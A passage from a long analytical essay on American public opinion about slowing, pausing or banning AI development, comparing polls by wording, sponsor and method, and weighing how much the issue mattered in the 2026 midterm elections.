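Support is lower when polls ask directly about slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while nearly a third took neither side. In an Ipsos poll in March, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by a consumer advocacy group. People tend to find it easier to agree with a statement than to judge whether something is good or bad, so the difference is poor evidence that support for a slowdown weakened over the summer.

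In August 2023 Vox reported the best-known poll result on slowing AI down, with 72% of voters for slowing down and 8% for speeding up. YouGov had surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute. Five months later the polling company Verasight told people, before they answered, that some say faster development will make lives better and economies richer, while others say the technology poses safety risks and should slow down. According to Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, 47% sided with slowing down, 24% with speeding up and 29% with neither. Half of those who sided with slowing down fully favoured it.

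More people favoured slowing AI down than speeding it up in all three polls, by nine to one in the campaigners' poll, two to one in Verasight's and about four to one in Reuters/Ipsos's. The 72% is still a poor guide to current opinion, because independent pollsters have since found fewer people in favour of slowing down and many more in the middle.

### A pause, or not until it is safe

A stronger demand is that companies pause, or not start until the technology is shown to be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the institute's autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults. Respondents read that companies intended to build superhuman AI, which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn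 of extreme risks. After reading this, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable.

In the Future of Life Institute's full results, that 64% is made up of 30% who said "never" and about 34% who would allow superhuman AI on conditions. For expert-level AI, which would match skilled human experts, 17% said never and 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible.

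Respondents also rated a list of policies one at a time, and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, while 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. People could support several policies, and they did. Regulation like that for medicines and regulation like that for software were both among the three most popular approaches, although medicines need years of testing before sale and most software needs none. Among people who scored low on a quiz about what AI can do, heavy regulation was the most popular policy and an immediate pause the second, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. Some of them were probably agreeing with each policy regardless of what it was.

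Bryson Gillette, the public affairs firm that ran the institute's survey, polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The question about building it had no "until it is safe" condition, which may be why opposition was lower than the 64% of a year earlier, even after a summer of alarming news.

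Earlier in September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had combined a ban and a pause in one bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

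In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% said they would support the proposal and 25% said they would oppose it, according to Common Dreams. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The results came out the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the publicity that followed had little or no effect on them.

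This is the most striking number that campaigners have, and there are reasons to discount it. The proposal joined a temporary pause to a permanent ban, so a voter who liked only the pause had to accept or reject both. The Republican figure also looks high. Later that month, 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and it would be odd if more of them wanted to halt advanced AI than thought it was moving too quickly. (Likely voters differ from adults in general, though probably not by that much.)

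The institute's survey gives a rough idea of how many supporters want the ban to be permanent. If 30% of voters would still say "never" to superhuman AI, then at least 38 of the 68 points of support came from people who would accept it on conditions or have no firm view. That is a narrow majority of supporters, so if the share saying "never" rose by about five points in the intervening year, most of the 68% could favour a permanent ban over a conditional one.

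### A full stop

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults, taken from 16 to 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most wanted AI development slowed, but very few wanted it stopped.

Americans' support for banning AI research depends on the alternative, according to a poll by the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank. The Greek Courier (2026), which reposted a news article on the poll, reports that Americans preferred regulating AI to banning further research by 62% to 18%. When the only alternative to a ban was unregulated development, 30% favoured a ban and 34% favoured letting development continue. So at least 12% of the public would ban AI research only if regulation weren't an option. A government that refuses to regulate might therefore increase support for a ban.

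The polls discussed so far line up like this, from the mildest demand to the strongest:

| Demand | Poll | Who ran or paid for it | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | University centre | 65% | 8% (26% about right) |
| Careful rather than rapid development | Balara, December 2025 | News organisation | about 80% | about 20% |
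| A slowdown | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | News agency | 55% | 13% |
| No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Campaigning nonprofit | 64% | 16% |
| A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Common Dreams, September 2026 | Progressive polling firm | 68% | 25% |
| A ban on AI research instead of regulation | The Greek Courier, winter 2025–26 | Democratic think tank | 18% | 62% |
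| An end to AI development | CBS News, September 2026 | News organisation | very few | most wanted it slowed |

As the demands get stronger, a majority backs every proposal down to the Sanders-Casar bill, and then support drops below 20%. One reason is that superintelligence does not exist yet, so banning it would take away nothing voters use today, while a ban on all AI research threatens things they have or hope for. The question format is probably the other reason. In the rows with a majority for a pause or ban, people judged one proposal or one technology. CBS and Searchlight offered a stronger remedy alongside a milder one, and people chose the milder. Only comparisons like these show which remedy people like best, and in them people prefer slowing and regulating AI.

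New data centres are the one thing that a majority would like to stop. In the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, 66% opposed new data centres in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, while support for more regulation barely changed. Since frontier models need enormous amounts of computing, blocking data centres could slow AI more than many of the rules that people say they want. But someone worried about electricity bills may oppose a data centre without caring how fast AI improves.

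### Slower, but faster than China

Most respondents to the CBS poll wanted AI development slowed, yet most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

The two majorities may not be the same people. If 55% of adults held each view, as few as 10% could hold both (55 + 55 − 100). But the overlap is probably larger. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% would hold back superhuman AI and 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop it, so at least 23% gave both answers.

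Those 23% aren't necessarily confused, because the United States could slow down and remain faster than China if China slowed too, or if the American lead were large enough. Few Americans believe in such a lead, however. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure.

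People might also want a lead so that it can be used for safety. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll, which TIME reported, 50% of voters wanted the US to use its advantage to stop anyone from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted the US to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

The simplest explanation is that people want both safety and a lead over China, but want safety more. When asked only about China, they say they want to be ahead, but when asked to choose between the two, most choose safety. Reuters/Ipsos found in September that 73% put safety before staying ahead. In the Searchlight poll, about two-thirds wanted the government to regulate AI for safety and privacy even if that slowed American development compared with China's. AP-NORC did not ask people to choose, but human control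 still came far ahead of competition with China.

Pew found that 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), as were people aged 65 and over compared with those under 30 (56% against 26%). Balara described the voters who preferred rapid development as more often men, Republicans and over 65. The argument that a slowdown helps China would probably appeal most to these groups.

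America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, tested that argument. In a poll conducted by mid-2024, it asked Americans which AI policies they preferred, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. The share who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, a big change for a single prompt. Even so, two-thirds did not choose maximum speed, and the pollster had no interest in making people cautious.

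The same research found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. That is a problem for campaigners who want China and the United States to slow down together. A voter who would accept a slowdown only if China joined in, but expects China to cheat, would tell a pollster that AI should slow down and still oppose the United States slowing on its own. The polls don't show how many of the 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll think that way, though the 73% who put safety before staying ahead suggest that most don't.

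Others reject the premise of the race. Stephanie Stewart, the Utah science teacher, said in the Los Angeles Times that she didn't understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Only 5% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on American competition with China over ten years, while 43% expected a negative one and 30% weren't sure. Some of the 43% may have meant that the rivalry would become more dangerous, and others that the United States would lose it.

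### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

Sponsorship alone does not seem to explain the results, since campaigners' polls do not always find more support for caution than independent ones. The AI Policy Institute found 72% in favour of slowing AI down, higher than any later poll. But when respondents chose between careful and rapid development, 75% favoured careful development in the institute's poll and about 80% did in Fox News's. The two questions differed, however. The institute described its careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which makes it sound like a national security policy.

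Support for regulating AI can be lower when a poll question mentions slower progress. *Instead of Listening to Americans*, from the progressive group Demand Progress, reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before release, but 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". Demand Progress also quotes a higher figure from Gallup, which found that 80% wanted the government to prioritise safety even if that slowed development.

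Some of the better evidence that the public wants safeguards comes from research that Gallup co-sponsored with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Gallup concluded that Americans favour both American advancement in AI and keeping rules on safety and data security.

Sponsors disagree most sharply about who should write the rules. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology companies, reported in November 2025 that 75% of voters wanted a single national AI policy, and that 68% thought state and local authorities might lack the knowledge to find security weaknesses and should not set AI security standards. A YouGov poll that month for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that 57% opposed efforts in Congress to block state AI regulation through a military spending bill and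 19% supported them, according to Public Citizen's memo.

Both results can be accurate, because few people want the states blocked while there are no federal rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 50% of voters would allow state rules only until there is a federal law, 20% would allow them permanently, and 16% would forbid them. Many in the first group presumably want one national policy eventually, which fits TechNet's result. A company that cites TechNet's figure to defeat a state law today would be using their answer to support something they oppose.

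TechNet also found that 69% were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI. Like the CBS result, this is compatible with majority support for a slowdown, but it lets each side quote a large majority to Congress. The campaigners' claims are in one respect more modest than their slogans. In its 2026 account, the AI Policy Institute describes voters as wanting advanced AI "built under binding standards, kept under human control, and stoppable", which describes people who expect companies to keep building it.

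## How much do the answers depend on the question?

A sceptic can accept every figure in the polls and still doubt that they measure a majority, because some respondents may have had no opinion until they were asked. If there are many such respondents, the majority exists only when people are polled. Researchers have studied such answers since the 1960s and know several ways a question can produce an opinion, each of which would leave signs in the AI polls.

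### Answers from people without an opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, drew on interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers varied between interviews almost as if they had chosen at random. Converse called such answers non-attitudes in a 1970 essay.

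National totals can hide changes in individual people's answers, because those who switch in one direction cancel out those who switch in the other. The Annenberg centre found almost the same support for more regulation in two surveys of largely the same people, but many of them may still have answered without a settled opinion. To rule that out, the centre would have to count how many individuals gave the same answer both times.

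Random answers alone could not produce the results on pace, however. People who chose at random between "too quickly" and "too slowly" would split evenly, but Pew Research Center found that 63% said "too quickly" and 2% said "too slowly". Pew also varied which option came first, so their order does not explain the gap.

Non-attitudes need not be random, though. Around 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had invented, and about a third gave an opinion on it. When the researchers first offered people the chance to say they had no opinion, the share fell to about one in ten. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with real bills that hardly anybody had heard of. According to *Fictitious issues revisited*, a later study of such questions, respondents try to work out what the question means and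 then answer according to their party loyalties and the political talk of the day.

A poll respondent who knows nothing about the speed of AI research could hear "artificial intelligence" and "too quickly", think of technology companies she dislikes, and answer accordingly. The same kind of reaction might help explain why Republicans' answers moved closer to Trump's position between May and September.

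Pew and YouGov let people avoid giving an opinion by adding an answer to the list, which encouraged this less strongly than the approach Bishop's team used. Only 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", and 12% of YouGov's chose "Don't know". Just 3% told Pew that they had heard nothing about AI, so most respondents had some basis for an opinion. But the rest were evenly split between those who had heard a lot and those who had heard a little, and an opinion based on a little may not be worth much.

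A pollster could run a stricter test by first asking people whether they have thought about the speed of AI at all, and putting the pace question only to those who say yes. This kind of screening question usually removes more people than a no-opinion option at the end of a list of answers. Pew's 63% would fall below half of all adults if about one in five of the people who said "too quickly" dropped out, which could easily happen and would be cheap to test.

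### Opinions put together on the spot

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller explained unstable answers differently. He argued that most people have many half-formed and sometimes conflicting thoughts on an issue, and answer a survey question from whichever come to mind most readily. A 1987 pilot study for the National Election Studies, a long-running series of surveys of American voters, examined this directly. Interviewers asked people to describe what was on their minds as they answered, then repeated the questions about a month later.

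On Zaller's account, people can sincerely hold conflicting views, and the question determines which one comes to mind, so a reminder can shift answers without changing anybody's mind. That is roughly what happened when America's New Majority Project reminded people of China. The account also makes sense of the CBS poll, in which most people wanted AI slowed and most wanted to stay ahead of China.

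If Zaller is right, the 63% reflects the mix of things Americans have recently heard about AI, which can change. The figure might fall after a year of advertisements about cancer cures, or rise after a year of break-ins by AI models. Campaigners who assume the majority will last are therefore taking a risk.

But Zaller has since acknowledged that his book left out some kinds of opinion, including attitudes that political leaders find hard to shape and that citizens "may not be able to articulate in response to survey prompts". Unease about AI could be one of these. Some people who told Pew they weren't sure might have an aversion to AI they have trouble putting into words, so the polls could understate concern.

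James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think if they had more time. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider the issue, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often change substantially, and that the parties can move closer together on complicated policy questions. AI policy seems similarly complicated.

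A deliberative poll on the pace of AI would show whether the majority persists after people have thought about the issue, but it would be weaker evidence of whether that majority exists now. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the result describes a hypothetical public that is better informed than the real one, and participants still choose among options that the organisers wrote. The paper also mentions a more radical criticism from sociologists that public opinion is itself an artefact of polling, since somebody always has to choose how to frame the question. That criticism applies equally to polls that find little support for a slowdown. No single wording is neutral enough to settle the matter, so it makes sense to compare results from many.

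### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Many people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, some respondents had to agree or disagree that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and others got the same sentence with the two causes swapped. Nearly 60% of each group agreed.

The pace question avoids this problem because it asks people to choose a speed. Polls on remedies often have it. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to animals and AI, runs a survey called Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS). In 2023, 71% of its respondents supported government regulation that slows down AI development, and 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. Respondents rated statements such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" from 1 (strongly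 disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of the survey.

One of the statements was the same sentence with "oppose" in place of "support", and 37% agreed with that. Since 71% and 37% add up to 108%, at least 8% of respondents agreed with both. The two results also allow a rough correction. Suppose that the habit of agreeing added the same number of points, b, to each:

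true support + b = 71, and true opposition + b = 37

Subtracting one equation from the other removes b and leaves support 34 points ahead of opposition, however strong the habit is. If everybody took one side or the other, true support would be 67% and opposition 33%. Neutral respondents would lower both figures but not change the gap.

The AIMS survey's 63% support for a ban looks too high, and there is no reversed version of the question to correct it. The Future of Life Institute's survey also let respondents choose to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe, and only 30% said "never". Many of the people who agreed to a ban in the AIMS survey would probably have chosen a similar condition if it had been offered.

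Leaving out a middle answer can also create majorities. Schuman and Presser found that many people choose a middle position when a question offers one and pick a side when it doesn't. That may partly explain why about 80% chose careful development in the Fox News poll, which had no middle option, while 47% wanted AI slowed in Verasight's, which had one.

A choice experiment removes the habit of agreeing with survey statements, because respondents choose between options. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or warfare. They then saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in that area and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments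 or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about 56% of the time against 44%. If the researchers drew each proposal's features independently, these figures understate the preference, because both proposals would have had the same aim in half of the pairs. When the aims differed, people would have chosen the safety proposal about 62% of the time (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 62 = 56). The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to distinguish from chance.

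This is good evidence that Americans lean towards caution even when the question doesn't ask them to agree with a statement. The lean is smaller than a Fox-style choice between two slogans suggests. It also concerns the aim of regulation, so someone could prefer safety rules and still be happy with the current pace of AI development.

### Rewording the pause question in 2023

Shortly after the pause letter of March 2023, YouGov tested three descriptions of it. Between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suspected that the wording encouraged people to say yes. In one version, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. In April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults about a pause, telling them only that "some" technology leaders had signed and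 briefly describing why others disagreed.

Support was 51% and opposition 25%, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. So the new wording lowered support by at most 7 to 10 points, and supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one. The opposing argument probably did not cause the drop, because one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and 60% still supported a pause.

The fall may not be due to wording. Rethink Priorities used a different panel of volunteers and a different way of adjusting the results to match the population. It also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 70% in favour. Monmouth University had asked this in very similar words in January and found 55%. Since two pollsters differed by 15 points on nearly the same question within three months, a gap of 7 to 10 points on different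 questions is not surprising.

People's overall judgement of AI varied much more between polls than their support for a pause. Monmouth found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good, while Rethink Priorities found 48% and 31%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots, and Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm. Campaigners who cite polls in which most Americans expect AI to do harm are therefore using less reliable evidence than those who cite support for a pause.

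Rethink Priorities warned that the subject of its survey was complicated and probably new to most respondents, and that more work was needed to make sure the questions were not picking up "pseudo-opinions".

### The ban on slaughterhouses

Animal welfare campaigners have already had a version of this argument, and their supposed majority held up much worse. In October 2017 the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,094 American adults. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reported that, among respondents with an opinion, 49% supported a ban on factory farming, 47% a ban on slaughterhouses and 33% a ban on all animal farming. Support for banning slaughterhouses was 43% when people with no opinion were included.

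Only about 1% of Americans appear to be vegetarian, and 97% of the survey's respondents agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. Some campaigners still took the results as a reason to make bolder demands. Another team, which found the results outrageous, repeated the survey and got much the same answers. It then asked supporters of the ban whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that they couldn't eat meat without slaughterhouses. More than a quarter said they had not known.

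In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* described a ban on slaughterhouses as a proposal in Congress and gave an argument for and an argument against it. Of 2,698 respondents, 16% supported the ban and 68% opposed it, whereas the original wording had produced a near-even split, with 43% in support. In a smaller experiment with 700 people, support was 20%, and only 8% among those who also had to explain their answer, though the two groups were too small to be sure that explaining made the difference. The study did not test the original wording alongside the new one, so it could not separate the effect of the arguments from that of other changes.

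When the same organisation reworded the AI pause question in a similar way, people who took a side still favoured a pause by two to one. One reason for the difference is that nearly everyone who agreed to ban slaughterhouses eats meat and would have been affected by the ban, whereas a pause on training new models takes away nothing that people use now. Respondents may also feel more pressure to condemn cruelty to animals than to condemn AI research.

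The comparison shows where support for slowing AI could be weak. Pollsters have mentioned downsides such as slower progress or delayed breakthroughs, but these are far less personal than giving up meat. A voter who supports a pause might reconsider if it weakened her pension fund, or if opponents persuaded her that it would delay a new drug for her husband's illness by years. A test that named such losses would be closer to what people would hear in a real political fight.

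In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses inside the city limits. That share is similar to the Sentience Institute's figure, but the group behind the measure objected only to having a slaughterhouse nearby. Opposition to local data centres may likewise be a poor guide to what people think about AI.

### How much is unease about science in general?

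Some people who say that AI is advancing too fast might say the same of anything new. American surveys have included the statement "Science makes our way of life change too fast" since 1979, when 53% agreed. Agreement fell to 37% in 1990 and was back at 51% in 2016, according to the National Science Board's *Public assessment of whether science makes life change too fast* (2018). In 2022 it was 47%, according to *Science and Technology* from NCSES, the federal agency that compiles statistics on science. About half of the country has held this view at various times over four decades, but it has not led to a large movement to slow down science. This is a reason to doubt that a majority in a poll will become a political force.

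Subtracting the general figure from the AI figure gives an idea of how much of the concern is about AI in particular. The result depends heavily on which survey of science one uses:

| Survey of views on science | Year | Answers offered | Science too fast | Pew's 63% on AI minus that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSES | 2022 | Strongly agree to strongly disagree | 47% | 16 points |
| Pew Research Center | 2023 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly | 33% | 30 points |
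| NORC | 2025 | Agree or disagree | 29% | 34 points |

The 2025 figure comes from NORC's *Americans' Evolving Views on Science* (2025), which used the same panel as the AP-NORC polls. NORC compared it with 41% in 1998 and concluded that the public had become more comfortable with the pace of science. But 47% had agreed with nearly the same statement only three years earlier, and opinion on science rarely moves 18 points that quickly. NORC seems to have gone back to an older version of the question, which the General Social Survey codebook (entry *scichng*) dates to 1988. Most of its respondents also answered online, with no interviewer they might feel inclined to agree with. Much of the apparent change is probably due to differences in the wording and in how people were surveyed.

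Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Positive Views of Science Continue to Decline* (2023) offers the fairest comparison, because Pew used the same panel and the same three speeds as in its AI question. The 63% who think AI is moving too quickly is 30 points higher than the share who said so of science. If views on science have not changed since 2023, at least 30% of adults think AI is moving too quickly but don't think so of science. The true share is higher if some people think science is moving too quickly but AI is not. General unease therefore accounts for at most about half of the 63%. Pew also offered "not sure" only in the AI question, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

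The gap between opinions on AI and on science in general differs greatly by party. In 2023, 43% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats said that science was changing life too quickly. When AP-NORC asked about AI in September 2026, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said "too fast". The gap is 11 points among Republicans and 52 among Democrats. This rough comparison of two pollsters' figures suggests that general unease about change could explain most of the Republican answers and less than a third of the Democratic ones.

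Only 24% of adults under 30 thought science was moving too quickly, compared with 37% of those aged 65 and over, but every age group gave about the same answer to Pew's AI question. So young Americans are the most likely to be reacting to AI in particular.

The pattern is the same for knowledge. In 2018, 61% of the people who knew the fewest basic scientific facts agreed that science makes life change too fast, compared with 36% of those who knew the most (National Science Board, 2020). Lundgren and Tallberg found the opposite for AI regulation in their seven countries, where support was higher among educated people and those who knew more about AI. Supporting regulation isn't the same as wanting slower development, so this isn't conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about AI is mainly a fear of the unfamiliar.

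### Where the polls agree

Defenders of the majority claim can reply that wording has never reversed the result. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said the pace was "too fast", just short of a majority, while 2.5% said "too slow", 30% were content with the pace and 19% were uncertain. The 2026 polls on pace all found a majority saying "too fast", however respondents were recruited, and few people in any of them chose "too slow".

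In 2023, 15% of Americans told Pew that science was changing life too slowly, so people are willing to give that answer about other things. This is evidence against the idea that hardly anybody says "too slow" about AI because it sounds reckless.

The agreement between pollsters is weaker evidence than it looks. Rethink Priorities pointed out, in its work on slaughterhouses, that repeating a question only shows that it gets the same answer. Three surveys by the Sentience Institute and one by an independent team had all found high support for a ban on slaughterhouses, which most people turned out to oppose. The polls on the pace of AI are also much alike, and apart from adding a "not sure" option, pollsters have done little to test whether the majority would hold up under different questions.

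Questions about remedies have been tested more rigorously, with fairly consistent results. When Rethink Priorities and Verasight mentioned the arguments on both sides, supporters of a pause or slowdown outnumbered opponents by about two to one. Correcting the AIMS answers for people's tendency to agree with statements gives about the same ratio for regulation that slows AI down, and the choice experiment gives a slightly lower ratio for safety over innovation.

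Whether the Americans who want AI slowed are a majority depends mostly on how many people the question lets take a middle position. In polls with a middle option, support for a pause or slowdown was 47% (Verasight), 51% (Rethink Priorities) and 55% (Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026). Campaigners can safely say that Americans who want AI slowed outnumber those on the other side by about two to one, but not that seven in ten want it slowed.

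## How much does the issue matter to voters and governments?

A two-to-one lead in the polls has little effect by itself, because each voter has one vote to cover every issue. Its effect depends on salience, the weight voters give an issue relative to all the others. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, of whom 650 want AI slowed, 100 want it to go ahead at full speed and the rest have no preference. If 2% of the 650 would abandon a candidate who opposed them on AI, that candidate would lose 13 votes. If half of the 100 would do the same, a candidate who opposed them would lose 50. A candidate who wants to win therefore sides with the 100. The larger group has equal influence only when about 8% of its members (50 out of 650) are ready to vote on the issue.

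American gun law is the usual example. In April 2013 around nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but a proposal to require them got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. It failed partly because of the Senate's rules, but also because many opponents would vote, donate and write letters over guns alone, and few supporters would.

No comparable bloc of voters has formed against slowing AI development. Few Americans object to a slowdown, and there is no sign that many of them would base their vote on it. The minority that feels strongly consists of AI companies and their investors, who have few votes but a great deal of money.

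### Where AI ranks

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the closest category to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% or less in every month from spring to autumn 2026, a period that included the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so these results can't show whether concern about it rose or fell. The question also misses some concern about AI, since someone who fears losing their job to it may answer "unemployment".

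After the November midterm elections, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, also found that only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. He reported the figure at a Newsweek event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

CNN's voter poll in November found something very different, with 23% calling AI and data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% calling them a major factor, for a total of 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

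| Poll in 2026 | What people did | AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring to autumn | Named the country's most important problem unprompted | 1% or less |
| Cygnal, in Mills, November | Said what drove their vote | 1% |
| CNN, November | Rated the issue "crucial" to their vote | 23% |
| CNN, November | Rated it "crucial" or "a major factor" | 56% |

These results are consistent because voters who rate issues one at a time can call all of them crucial, and many did. About nine in ten told CNN that corruption or the cost of living was crucial or a major factor. According to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, slightly more than the share for the cost of living and more than twice the share for AI. When voters must choose a single issue, very few choose AI.

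Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) places AI in the middle of the public's economic concerns. In a survey of 5,062 adults just before and after the White House Accord, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. That is about the same share as for people unable to find work (48%) and well above the stock market (21%), but far below petrol and energy (74%), food and consumer goods (73%) and health care (69%). Worry about petrol and energy had risen 31 points since January, before the war with Iran began. Concern about AI could rise similarly if it raised people's bills or put them out of work, but campaigners are unlikely to produce a rise that large by explaining the issue.

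Data-centre construction matters more to people who live near a data centre. It came last in a February Politico poll that let Americans choose up to three top issues, according to an article reposted by Viral Trends Report (2026). But 30% of those living within a mile of a data centre said the issue would play a role in the November elections, compared with 17% of the public overall.

Organisation does not guarantee that an issue will matter to voters either. Environmentalists have a name, large membership groups and decades of marches, yet climate change came last of 11 issues in Gallup's October poll of registered voters. It was extremely important to the vote of 29%, compared with 50% each for the economy and health care, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. A name and an organisation might turn more of the people worried about AI into activists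 without making AI a higher priority for everybody else.

### What the midterms showed

AI's low rank matters less when voters can decide on it separately. On 3 November, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, Mills reported. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in those places.

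This is the strongest evidence so far that dislike of some part of the AI industry carries over into how people vote. However, the places that voted were not typical, since measures usually reach the ballot where a dispute already exists. Voters were also judging data centres rather than the speed of research. In an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% raised environmental harm, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

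Elections for office are harder to interpret. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who co-wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, calling the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

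CBS News found that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, but this does not show that AI won House seats for the party. Most opponents would have backed Democrats even if the issue had changed no votes, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. In the August survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed them in their communities. According to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), the electorate was 34% Democratic, 33% Republican and 33% independent, and Democrats won 98% of their own party's voters, 6% of Republicans and 56% of independents. If opponents of data centres had voted like others with the same party affiliation, they would have backed Democrats by about 60% to 39%, compared with about 54% to 44% among all voters.

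The August survey did control for party, ideology and demographic traits, and still found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic. That is better evidence, but it is a correlation in a small sample three months before the election. People who had already settled on a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

Opposition to Donald Trump is a much simpler explanation than AI for the Democrats' House win. In ABC's poll, 43% of House voters said they were voting to oppose him, and 96% of them chose Democrats, according to The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*. Anti-Trump voters who chose Democrats therefore made up 41% of the electorate and about three-quarters of the Democratic vote. CBS News found that Republicans who disliked data centres mostly stayed with their party. AI could still have tipped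 close races, because a shift of one or two points would be enough to do so but too small for a national poll to detect.

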